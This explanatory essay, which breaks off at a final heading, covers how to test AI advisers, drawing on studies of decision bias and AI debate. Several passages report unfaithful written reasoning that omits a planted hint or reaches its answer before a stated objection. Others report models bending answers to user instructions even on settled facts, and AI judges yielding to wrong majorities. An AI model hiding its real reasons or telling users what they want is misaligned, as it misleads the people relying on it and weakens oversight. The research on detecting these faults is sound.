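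*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this method on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On questions that mostly tested recall, answers forced at the very start usually matched the model's final answer, but another model reading the reasoning couldn't tell what the answer would be until much later. On graduate-level science questions, early answers were not much better than guesses and improved as the reasoning went on. The reasoning therefore seemed to help the model reach its answer on hard questions, more clearly in DeepSeek-R1 than in gpt-oss-120b.

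Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning typically reaches a point where the model moves from tentative guesses to a stable, confident answer. This often happens in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and later steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. If an adviser raises the ambulance objection after that point, the objection has no effect on the recommendation, even though it appears first.

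Phrases such as "on reflection" are only weak evidence of a real change of mind. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in answers where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot, but their results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same point as the phrase.

An unchanged answer isn't always a fault, because the objection may be weak or the adviser may have taken it into account before writing it down. The third check, planting an objection, deals with both possibilities. The tester adds a fact that the adviser couldn't have known and that should reverse the decision, for example that the bridge on the detour route can't carry fire engines. If the adviser still recommends closure as often as before, it isn't using the objections it reads.

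*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several related tests that researchers have used on written reasoning in general. One inserts a mistake into the reasoning, which should affect the answer if the model relies on that reasoning. Another replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler, and if the answer stays the same, the reasoning was unnecessary. A third paraphrases the reasoning, which shouldn't change the answer.

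### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives the answer

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects evidence that written reasoning often isn't faithful. In one set of tests, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually gave the suggested answer and wrote a justification for it, though they would often have chosen differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper also describes models that made a mistake in their written steps and then gave a correct answer without mentioning a correction, so something outside those steps must have produced the answer.

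Both models date from early 2025, and the tests used hints, not objections. The hint tests found influences that the reasoning left out, while the opposing-case test looks for an objection that appears in the reasoning but had no influence. In both cases, the text alone is not a reliable record of what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports from earlier work that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model. A city would therefore have to test its adviser on bridge decisions and not rely on results from exam questions.

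More encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted their answers to cases that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

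score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, the score is 30%, because accuracy rose by 7.5 of the 25 percentage points it could have gained. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

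However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

An explanation can describe a model's behaviour accurately even if the model wrote it after deciding. Mayne and colleagues measured how well explanations did this, and randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. They didn't measure whether writing the explanation changed the answer. A good score on their measure is therefore evidence that an adviser's stated reasons are informative, but not that it considered the opposing case before deciding.

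The car example suggests a practical check. *Position* (2026) describes a version in which the tester changes the factor the adviser called decisive and sees whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose the adviser writes, "Ambulances would lose only three minutes, and I would keep the bridge open if they lost more than ten." The tester changes the delay to twenty minutes in a fresh session. If the adviser still recommends closure, its stated reason was not the real one, or at least not the only one.

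### A responsiveness test on 100 cases

A good adviser should change its recommendation for a decisive objection and keep it after an irrelevant one. Testing either on its own would reward the wrong behaviour, because an adviser that always gives way passes the first test and one that never listens passes the second. The full test runs as follows:

1. Choose 100 cases with stated costs and record the adviser's recommendation in each.
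2. For each case, write a decisive objection that contains a new fact and makes another option cheaper.
3. Write an irrelevant objection of the same length and tone.
4. Put each objection in a fresh session with the original brief, and count how often the recommendation changes.

Suppose the adviser considers only closing the bridge, which would cost $5.0 million, and keeping it open, which would cost $4.0 million, and recommends keeping it open. The objection that a new inspection raised the estimated chance of collapse from 2% to 4% would be decisive, because keeping the bridge open would then cost $8.0 million. Objecting that the railings are forty years old would be irrelevant.

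Three advisers might produce these results:

| Behaviour | Changes for decisive objections | Changes for irrelevant objections | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 80 | 10 | 70 points | 60 to 80 points |
| Pliability | 80 | 75 | 5 points | −7 to 17 points |
| Ceremony | 5 | 5 | 0 points | −6 to 6 points |

The intervals are calculated as if the two rates were independent. The first adviser responds to the content of the objections. The second changes its decision after almost any objection, and a tester who tried only decisive objections would have rated it as highly as the first. The third accepts objections as a formality but keeps its decision, so asking it for an opposing case achieves nothing.

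As in a framing test, the tester also needs a baseline from repeated samples with no objection added. If the recommendation changes in 8 of 100 repeats, nearly all of the first adviser's 10 changes for irrelevant objections are probably random variation. Without this baseline, a model that answers almost at random can seem hard to persuade. Suttle and Lillis found that GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by the advocate's skill. Yet it reversed 58% of its decisions when the order changed, and 82% when a new prompt included an argument for the other side. It probably seemed hard to persuade only because it couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

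If there are more than two options, it matters which one the adviser switches to. An adviser that responds to the 4% figure by recommending a new lamp on the bridge has changed its answer, but not because it understood the objection. The tester should count only switches to an option that the new fact supports.

A test can also include objections that are relevant but too weak to change the decision. If the new inspection puts the chance of collapse at 2.4%, keeping the bridge open has an expected cost of $4.8 million, still less than the cost of closing it. An adviser that switches to closure has recognized that the objection matters but overestimated how much. This mistake is easy to miss if every relevant objection in the test is decisive.

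Since the tester writes all the objections, an adviser could get the best result in the table without ever thinking of a decisive objection itself. The recall rate measures how often it does think of one. If the adviser finds the decisive objection in 60% of cases and acts on 80% of those the tester shows it, it will find and act on the objection in about 48% of cases, assuming it takes its own objections as seriously as the tester's.

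## Whether considering the opposing case improves decisions

An adviser that responds to good objections won't necessarily make better decisions, because there can be a persuasive case for a false answer too. The main argument for requiring an opposing case is that it corrects confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to judge that evidence less critically. If the bias comes from searching for evidence on only one side, prompting a search on the other should reduce it. Experiments with people and models support this, but the benefit is clearest when first answers are often wrong or when the search turns up new facts.

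### Considering the opposite

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates two purported studies, one seeming to show that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that agreed with them more convincing, so both could draw support from the same mixed evidence.

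Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 participants. In both, prompting people to consider the opposite view corrected bias more than instructing them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment concerned evidence on social issues, and the other concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The prompt was either a direct instruction or materials that made the opposite view easier to notice.

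*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes one such prompt, which asks readers whether they would think as well of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. People who already believe they are fair probably don't know what to change when told to be fair, but this question gives them something specific to do. Language models may have the same difficulty, since a general instruction to be objective made the small models tested by Hwang and colleagues change their decisions more often.

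The method has worked on other biases too. Axt and To report that people became less overconfident about trivia answers when they listed reasons the answers might be wrong. People guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano more accurately when they averaged their own guess with that of an imagined person who disagreed. Imagining a person who agreed helped less. In another experiment, people judged evidence more accurately after explaining two possible links, rather than one, between a personality trait and success as a firefighter. A follow-up found no benefit when the second explanation was implausible, so a token objection to closing a bridge probably wouldn't help either.

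Axt and To give three possible explanations for these results. People may split the difference between two possibilities, become less certain and move towards the middle, or judge each outcome by how easily they can imagine it. The first two would make judgements more moderate whether or not they were too extreme to begin with. For example, an official who is 90% sure that closure is best might drop to 70% after imagining the opposite, which would improve the judgement if the official was overconfident but worsen it if 90% was justified.

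Studies of anchoring suggest that considering the opposite works on practical judgements, but not always strongly. An anchor is a starting figure that pulls later estimates towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting relied less on an anchor after listing arguments against it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people with a high anchor put their likelihood of using a supplier again at 73.5%. Considering the opposite lowered this to 68.2% but made no clear difference to their rating of the supplier's service. The fall in likelihood was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts change in one direction only.

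### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

An organisation can assign someone to object to a plan it favours. A devil's advocate argues against the plan. In dialectical inquiry, the objector also proposes an alternative (*How to make the best decisions*, Spirituality & Health, 2018).

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improved group performance in past research, compared with relying on expert advice without conflict.

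The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is more sceptical of devil's advocates. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had a member who really held a minority view. In some groups, members knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Real dissent led to more and better solutions. According to Varol (2018), research of this kind finds little difference in original thinking between groups with a devil's advocate and groups with no dissenter. In an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their initial view.

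In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, while someone playing a role gives them no real opponent to argue with. She adds that a single challenger makes it easier for others to disagree with an otherwise unanimous majority, even when the challenger is wrong.

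These findings conflict less than they seem to. Schwenk compared the quality of judgements made with and without a devil's advocate, whereas Nemeth and her colleagues compared the solutions produced with a devil's advocate and with a real dissenter. A devil's advocate might therefore help a committee see what is wrong with closing a bridge without helping it think of an alternative such as a weight limit. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion. A city whose committee has members who already disagree should ask them to speak before it appoints a devil's advocate.

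An AI adviser's closest equivalent to a real dissenter is a run that reached the other conclusion. If 30 of 100 runs recommend keeping the bridge open, the city could take the opposing case from those runs instead of asking a run that recommended closure to argue the other side. None of these experiments involved AI, so it is unclear whether this would help. It may matter less whether a model believes the case it argues, since in the 2025 debates on moral dilemmas, models often wrote clearer arguments against their own beliefs than for them.

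### How models search for a hidden rule

Confirmation bias also affects which evidence a decision-maker collects. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and said they followed a hidden rule. To find the rule, people proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set followed it. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12 and hear "yes", which fits the guess but also many other rules. Trying 1-2-3, which doesn't fit the guess, would be more useful, because a "yes" would show that the guess is wrong. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

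Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 found it eventually. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, measure the bias as he did:

ratio = tests that break the current guess ÷ tests that fit it

The people who were right first time had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of the task with 16 hidden rules and five starting sets for each, which made 80 games. A model could guess and test up to 45 times in each game. Every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that broke it, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. The researchers then tried two prompts that had helped people:

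- Think in opposites: choose a property of the last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. After 2-4-6, for example, a model might try odd numbers or a decreasing set.
- Dual goal: look for two rules, one called DAX and the other MED, which covers every set that DAX excludes. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a set that breaks the original rule is an example of the other rule and not just a failure.

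These are the shares of games in which the model found the hidden rule:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |
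| Average of the six above | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average of five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The main improvement the paper reports, from 42% to 56%, matches only the results for models that wrote out their reasoning. When models did not write out their reasoning, thinking in opposites helped a little and the dual goal made results slightly worse, perhaps because tracking two rules is harder.

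The prompts didn't work simply by making the models write more. Qwen3-14B wrote about as much per turn with the dual goal as with the ordinary prompt, but its success rate rose by 24 percentage points. Written reasoning helped without reducing the bias. Qwen3-32B found the rule more often with reasoning than without it (41% against 33%), although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A city therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will look for evidence against its own view.

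A test that fits the current guess can also refute it, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out about Wason's task in 1987. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a "no". The hidden rules in both studies were mostly broader than people's or models' guesses, which favours tests that don't fit the guess. The same prompts may help less when the first guess is too broad.

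The models also received a true answer after every test. An adviser that lists objections to closing a bridge receives no such answer unless somebody investigates the objections. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using an opposing case to decide what to inspect than for just writing one down. If the adviser cites cracks as evidence that the bridge is unsafe, the city should take a measurement that would differ if the cracks were harmless.

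Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on the tests the models had proposed when prompted to think in opposites, so that they would search this way without the prompt. The habit carried over to mathematics problems. Each time a model answered wrongly, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of one set of competition problems, compared with 33% for the original, and 40% of another set, compared with 30%. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were small enough to be due to chance.

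### Debate before a judge

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. It relies on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Two studies from 2024 suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A debate about an inspection report that the mayor hasn't read is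 closer to Khan's experiments.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate corrects beliefs that judges already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no stake in the result. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

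People were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, each person questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started with more mistakes to correct, which may explain some of its larger improvement. Its final accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

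The results for AI judges varied. These are the results for judges that received no instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. In another version, the researchers instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both gains were significant. The paper's title is too sweeping, since debate helped some AI judges. However, the second version is hard to interpret because the researchers told judges both to adopt a belief and to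 give it up if the arguments were good enough.

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they started with high scores and had little room to improve. If so, an AI judge might gain more from a debate about a local bridge, where the facts are in the city's files and not in the judge's training data.

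### Questioning an AI with both arguments in view

In practice, an official is more likely to question one adviser than to judge a formal debate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people question an AI that they know is usually right. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 freely before giving a final answer. Half first read a model's arguments for both possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

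People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who hadn't. The study found no significant overall benefit from the arguments, and neither group beat the 75% that GPT-3.5 scored alone. But when the AI's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more likely to get the question right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

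Reading both arguments also made people less willing to follow the AI. For someone who began at 50%, the average shift would have raised belief in the AI's answer to about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. This caution is useful when the AI is wrong, but in this study the AI was usually right. People who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for those who did not. The Brier score measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better.

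Critics of two-sided presentation worry about this kind of result, because giving each side the same space can make unequal evidence look equal. If an adviser is right about three bridges in four, an official who ignores that record whenever there are two well-written arguments loses useful information. In this experiment, the effect was on confidence, not accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that the group without the arguments gave better probabilities partly because it deferred to an AI that was usually right. With a less reliable AI, the same deference could make its probabilities worse.

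The city can reduce false balance by showing the adviser's track record and the evidence behind each argument. Leaving out weak objections would also avoid false balance, but then nobody could check whether they were weak.

### When the case for a false answer wins

A debate can also talk a judge out of a correct answer. Gemma's accuracy fell so far that it must have abandoned at least a third of its correct answers. Whether an opposing case helps overall depends on how many mistakes it corrects and how many correct decisions it spoils:

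new accuracy = old accuracy × (1 − share spoiled) + (1 − old accuracy) × share corrected

Suppose an opposing case corrects 40% of an adviser's wrong decisions and spoils 5% of its right ones. An adviser that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 73%, while one that starts at 95% falls to about 92%. The gains and losses cancel out at a starting accuracy of 40 ÷ (40 + 5), or about 89%. A highly accurate adviser has few wrong decisions to correct and many right ones to lose, so it benefits only if the opposing case spoils a much smaller share of its right decisions.

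This may partly explain why debate helped people, who started below 50%, more than it helped most AI judges. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 started at 85% and improved, while Gemma started at 72% and got much worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that Gemma and the other small models were too weak to evaluate the arguments. The human judges switched from wrong to right far more often than from right to wrong.

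Hearing only one side can make a judge less accurate. In experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges agreed with a single adviser more often when the adviser was a stronger model, whether it had been assigned the true or the false answer, and their accuracy fell. A judge who hears a skilful argument for a false answer also needs to hear the case for the true one.

Discussion among judges can also favour false answers. Carro and colleagues put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on panels of three or seven and had them discuss each debate. Judges in the minority often gave in, and those with the right answer did so more often than those with the wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models with different assigned backgrounds:

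| Panel | Right minority gave up its answer | Wrong minority adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between copies and varied judges was statistically clear only for panels of seven. The varied panels used both different models and different assigned backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

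Requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Human judges did better when the researchers combined their answers without discussion. When votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed a debate, their accuracy hardly changed. A city with several reviewers should therefore collect their verdicts separately and count them, because a meeting may only persuade the minority to conform.

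### When an objection only adds confidence

A committee that hears an objection every time may come to treat it as a formality, and then feel more confident in its plan because it heard the objection. The most direct evidence of this is that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their initial view.

Other kinds of checking can have a similar effect. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people answered 48 questions each after reading GPT-4's answer and researching it online for about 20 minutes. One group also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That group was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The extra confidence came from research in general, not from an opposing case, but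 it shows that people can check an answer carefully and become more confident in a mistake.

Confidence after hearing both sides is sometimes justified. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same analysis. Those judges had read a real attempt to refute each answer, which a routine objection may not be.

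Surviving an objection should raise confidence in a plan only if a bad plan is less likely to survive than a good one. Suppose a reviewer finds a fatal flaw in 60% of bad plans and wrongly reports one in 10% of good plans. Good plans then pass 90% of the time and bad plans 40%, so a good plan is 2.25 times as likely to pass. If the city was 70% confident that closing the bridge was a good plan, a pass should raise that to 84%. If the reviewer approves every plan, good and bad plans are equally likely to pass, and the city should stay at 70%.

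## When an interested party sets the question, the options or the arguments

The faults described so far, such as an adviser missing the weight limit, could all be accidents. But sometimes a person who gains from the decision also writes the question, draws up the options or supplies the arguments. A contractor who hopes to build a new bridge, for example, would like the city to think the old one is beyond repair. This kind of bias is harder to catch because the contractor can slant whichever input the city isn't testing.

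### Controlling the options

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an "agenda setter", an official who controls the options. The setter proposes one budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback specified by law takes effect, such as last year's budget.

Suppose a voter's ideal road budget is $50 million and the fallback is $20 million. The voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, so only the distance from $50 million matters. The fallback is $30 million too low, so the voter will accept anything less than $30 million too high:

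limit = ideal + (ideal − fallback) = 50 + (50 − 20) = $80 million

The voter is indifferent between $80 million and the fallback. A setter who wants to spend as much as possible can propose $79 million and win, because that is $29 million from the voter's ideal and the fallback is $30 million away. The voter would prefer $50 million to either, but it isn't on the ballot. The proposal also wins a referendum if most voters have symmetric preferences and an ideal of $50 million or more.

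A worse fallback gives the setter more room:

| Fallback | Limit on what the setter can pass |
|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million |
| $20 million | $80 million |
| $40 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | No increase |

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one to avoid keeping it. In a cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one, as long as replacement was worthwhile. Romer and Rosenthal also warn that making agencies justify their budgets from zero could raise spending, since a legislature will accept a large budget if the alternative is no service.

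A framing test doesn't detect the problem with the $79 million vote. The tester could describe the choice as spending $79 million or $20 million, as adding $59 million to the fallback or adding nothing, or as cutting nothing from the proposal or cutting $59 million. The voter rightly picks $79 million every time, because it is the better of the two options. An AI adviser choosing on the voter's behalf would also have a flip rate of zero. The opposing-case test may not help either. The best objection to $79 million is that it is far too much, but that doesn't make $20 million any better. Only the completeness test detects the problem, which is a loss from omission, because the ballot leaves out a budget that the voter would much prefer.

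The model assumes a single vote, full turnout and a setter who knows what every voter wants. Rosenthal later wrote in the essay *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. A setter who had to guess the voter's ideal would probably ask for less than $79 million, to be safe.

Allowing more than one vote can make the setter stronger. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, each put to a vote against whatever the last vote left in place. The setter always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the starting point, even though the voters are sophisticated. The result depends on a condition that holds when there are many kinds of policy to choose from. The condition fails when the only choice is the size of a budget, because once the budget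 reaches $79 million no majority wants to raise it. But a setter who divides road money among three districts can always offer two of them slightly more at the third's expense and keep some for herself.

A city that lets several AI advisers vote on a series of proposals could be open to the same tactic. One adviser with a consistent ranking is safer, because it accepts a new plan only if it ranks that plan above the previous one.

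The setter has power because nobody else can propose anything. If somebody else could put $50 million on the ballot, it would beat $79 million. Someone who writes an adviser's prompt can have even more power than Romer and Rosenthal's setter, because no law specifies the fallback. The contractor could ask the adviser to choose between replacing the bridge and leaving it to decay. The city should therefore let other people add options, and tell the adviser that it may propose its own.

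### When competing parties reveal the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out everything a decision-maker needs to know. In their model, the parties already have the information and can withhold it but can't falsify it.

Sometimes the city can learn the truth from just one interested party. Suppose the contractor has an inspection report that grades the bridge from 1 (sound) to 5 (dangerous), and wants the city to believe the grade is high. A contractor with a 5 will publish the report, so if no report appears, the city can rule out a 5. A contractor with a 4 would then rather publish than let the city suspect a lower grade, and the same is true of a 3 and then a 2. A city that follows this reasoning will treat silence as a 1, so the contractor can't gain by hiding the report.

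This works only if the city knows the report exists, understands what the contractor wants and is sceptical enough to draw the conclusion. A more trusting city might learn nothing from the silence. A haulage firm that has seen the report and wants the bridge to stay open would then help, because it would publish a low grade.

The two parties' interests have to be opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition from Milgrom and Roberts as requiring that, whatever the facts are, at least one party wants them known. A contractor and a ferry operator would both gain if the bridge closed, so neither would publish evidence that it is sound. The city would learn no more from hearing both than from hearing the contractor alone. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. In some settings,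 the city needs to hear from competing parties and also be sceptical of what they say.

The argument fails if the parties can make things up. A contractor who could invent a grade of 5 would do so whatever the real grade was, so the city would learn nothing from a published grade or from silence. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when advisers can manipulate what they report, communication works better the more closely their preferences match the decision-maker's.

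The city can therefore learn from people with opposed interests if they bring evidence it can check, such as documents and measurements, but for claims it can't check, it should rely more on people who want what it wants. Language models can produce a plausible figure for either side in seconds, so the city should require each opposing case they write to cite something in the file, and then check the citation.

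### Why two partisans may find more than one neutral investigator

Finding evidence often takes effort. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that when it does, two people who each work for one side may do better than one person who works for neither. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the model and extends it.

Suppose the bridge already has a weight limit, which the city could tighten, relax or leave alone. If the city has evidence for only one of the two changes, it will make that change. If it has evidence for both or neither, it will leave the limit alone. Looking for evidence for either change costs a consultant $10,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. The city can't watch the work. It can recognise good evidence but couldn't prove to a court what a consultant had found, so the only thing it can make the fee depend on is the decision.

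Suppose the city hires one consultant to look for reasons to tighten the limit and reasons to loosen it, and pays a fee only if the limit changes. The consultant looks first for reasons to tighten it and finds one. Looking for reasons to loosen it would cost the consultant another $10,000 and carry a 40% chance of losing the fee, because evidence on both sides would leave the limit unchanged. The consultant therefore stops, however large the fee is. Paying a fee when the limit stays the same doesn't solve the problem either, because a consultant who does no work can collect it.

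Now suppose the city hires two consultants and pays one only if it tightens the limit and the other only if it relaxes it. Each earns the fee when their own search succeeds and the other's fails:

fee × 0.4 × 0.6 = $10,000, so fee ≈ $41,700

Each consultant just breaks even at that fee, so a slightly higher fee makes the search worthwhile. The city pays an average of about $20,000 for both searches, which is what the work costs. Neither consultant would lose a fee by finding evidence for their own side.

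The consultants in this model can't forge or hide evidence. If they could, a fee of $41,700 for one particular decision would be a strong motive to do both. The argument also assumes that the city can't pay directly for evidence or check that a consultant has searched both sides. If it could do either, one neutral investigator would be enough.

Timing also affects the cost. When both consultants search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win the decision they are paid for and can only restore the status quo. Beniers and colleagues show that the city must then pay for that result too, which raises the total cost. Having one consultant finish before the other starts costs less, because the second fee can depend on what the first search found, but the decision takes longer. Most European countries set budgets in this sequence, with spending ministries arguing for more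 money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

An AI adviser doesn't receive a fee, so the theory gives no direct reason to split the work between two sessions. The theory would become relevant if developers trained the adviser with a reward that depended on the city's decision. The adviser could then learn to stop searching at the same point as the single consultant.

### Asking for a particular answer

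The user who asks an AI adviser a question may also want a certain answer. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested whether models give it. Their prompts began with a belief about one of ten topics, such as abortion, the French Revolution or the angles of a triangle, and each belief also appeared in its opposite form. Some prompts then asked only a yes-or-no question about the topic. Others first told the model to focus on evidence for the user's view or on evidence against it.

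Six models answered each of the 160 prompts ten times. Three of them did so at each of two reasoning settings, for a total of 14,400 answers. Because every belief appeared in both forms, a model that ignored the user would match the belief half the time and would comply with the instruction to support or challenge in half of its answers.

| Model | Answers that matched the stated belief | Answers that followed the instruction |
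|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 54.3% | 80.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 51.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 58.6% |

A stated belief alone had little influence. The match rate ranged from 43% to 57% across the topics and was significantly above half in four of them: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War. The instruction had a much stronger effect, with rates from 63% to 84%. It worked even on settled facts. When asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, models followed it in 75% of answers, and some cited spherical or hyperbolic geometry as justification. More reasoning effort made no systematic difference.

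The result for Gemini 3 Pro probably understates how much a stated belief influenced the model. The model gave no definite answer 7.6% of the time, and Adas and colleagues counted those replies as failures to match. Among its definite answers, about 54% matched. But they also treated ten repeats of one prompt as ten separate cases in their significance tests, which may have made small effects look more certain than they are.

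Asking a model to focus on evidence against one's view is a sensible way to get an opposing case, but the model's verdict changed too. If the city asks a session to argue one side, it should use that session only for arguments and get the recommendation from a separate one.

A question can also presuppose its answer. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. One original question was whether science has proved that small doses of MSG, a flavour enhancer, are harmful. They slanted it in one version by asking which health risks scientists had proved that MSG causes, and in another by asking which studies confirmed that it is safe. Rewording questions in this way substantially affected models' accuracy. The equivalent for the bridge would be to ask "Which defects make the bridge unsafe?" before anyone has established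 that it is.

To reduce the bias, Kim and Torr run several versions of one model, each with its internal state shifted by a different amount along a direction linked to the question's slant, and combine the answers. They report that this consistently reduced the bias. Most users would find it easier to have someone else remove the assumption from the question before it reaches the adviser.

### Why a stated belief is not an equivalent frame

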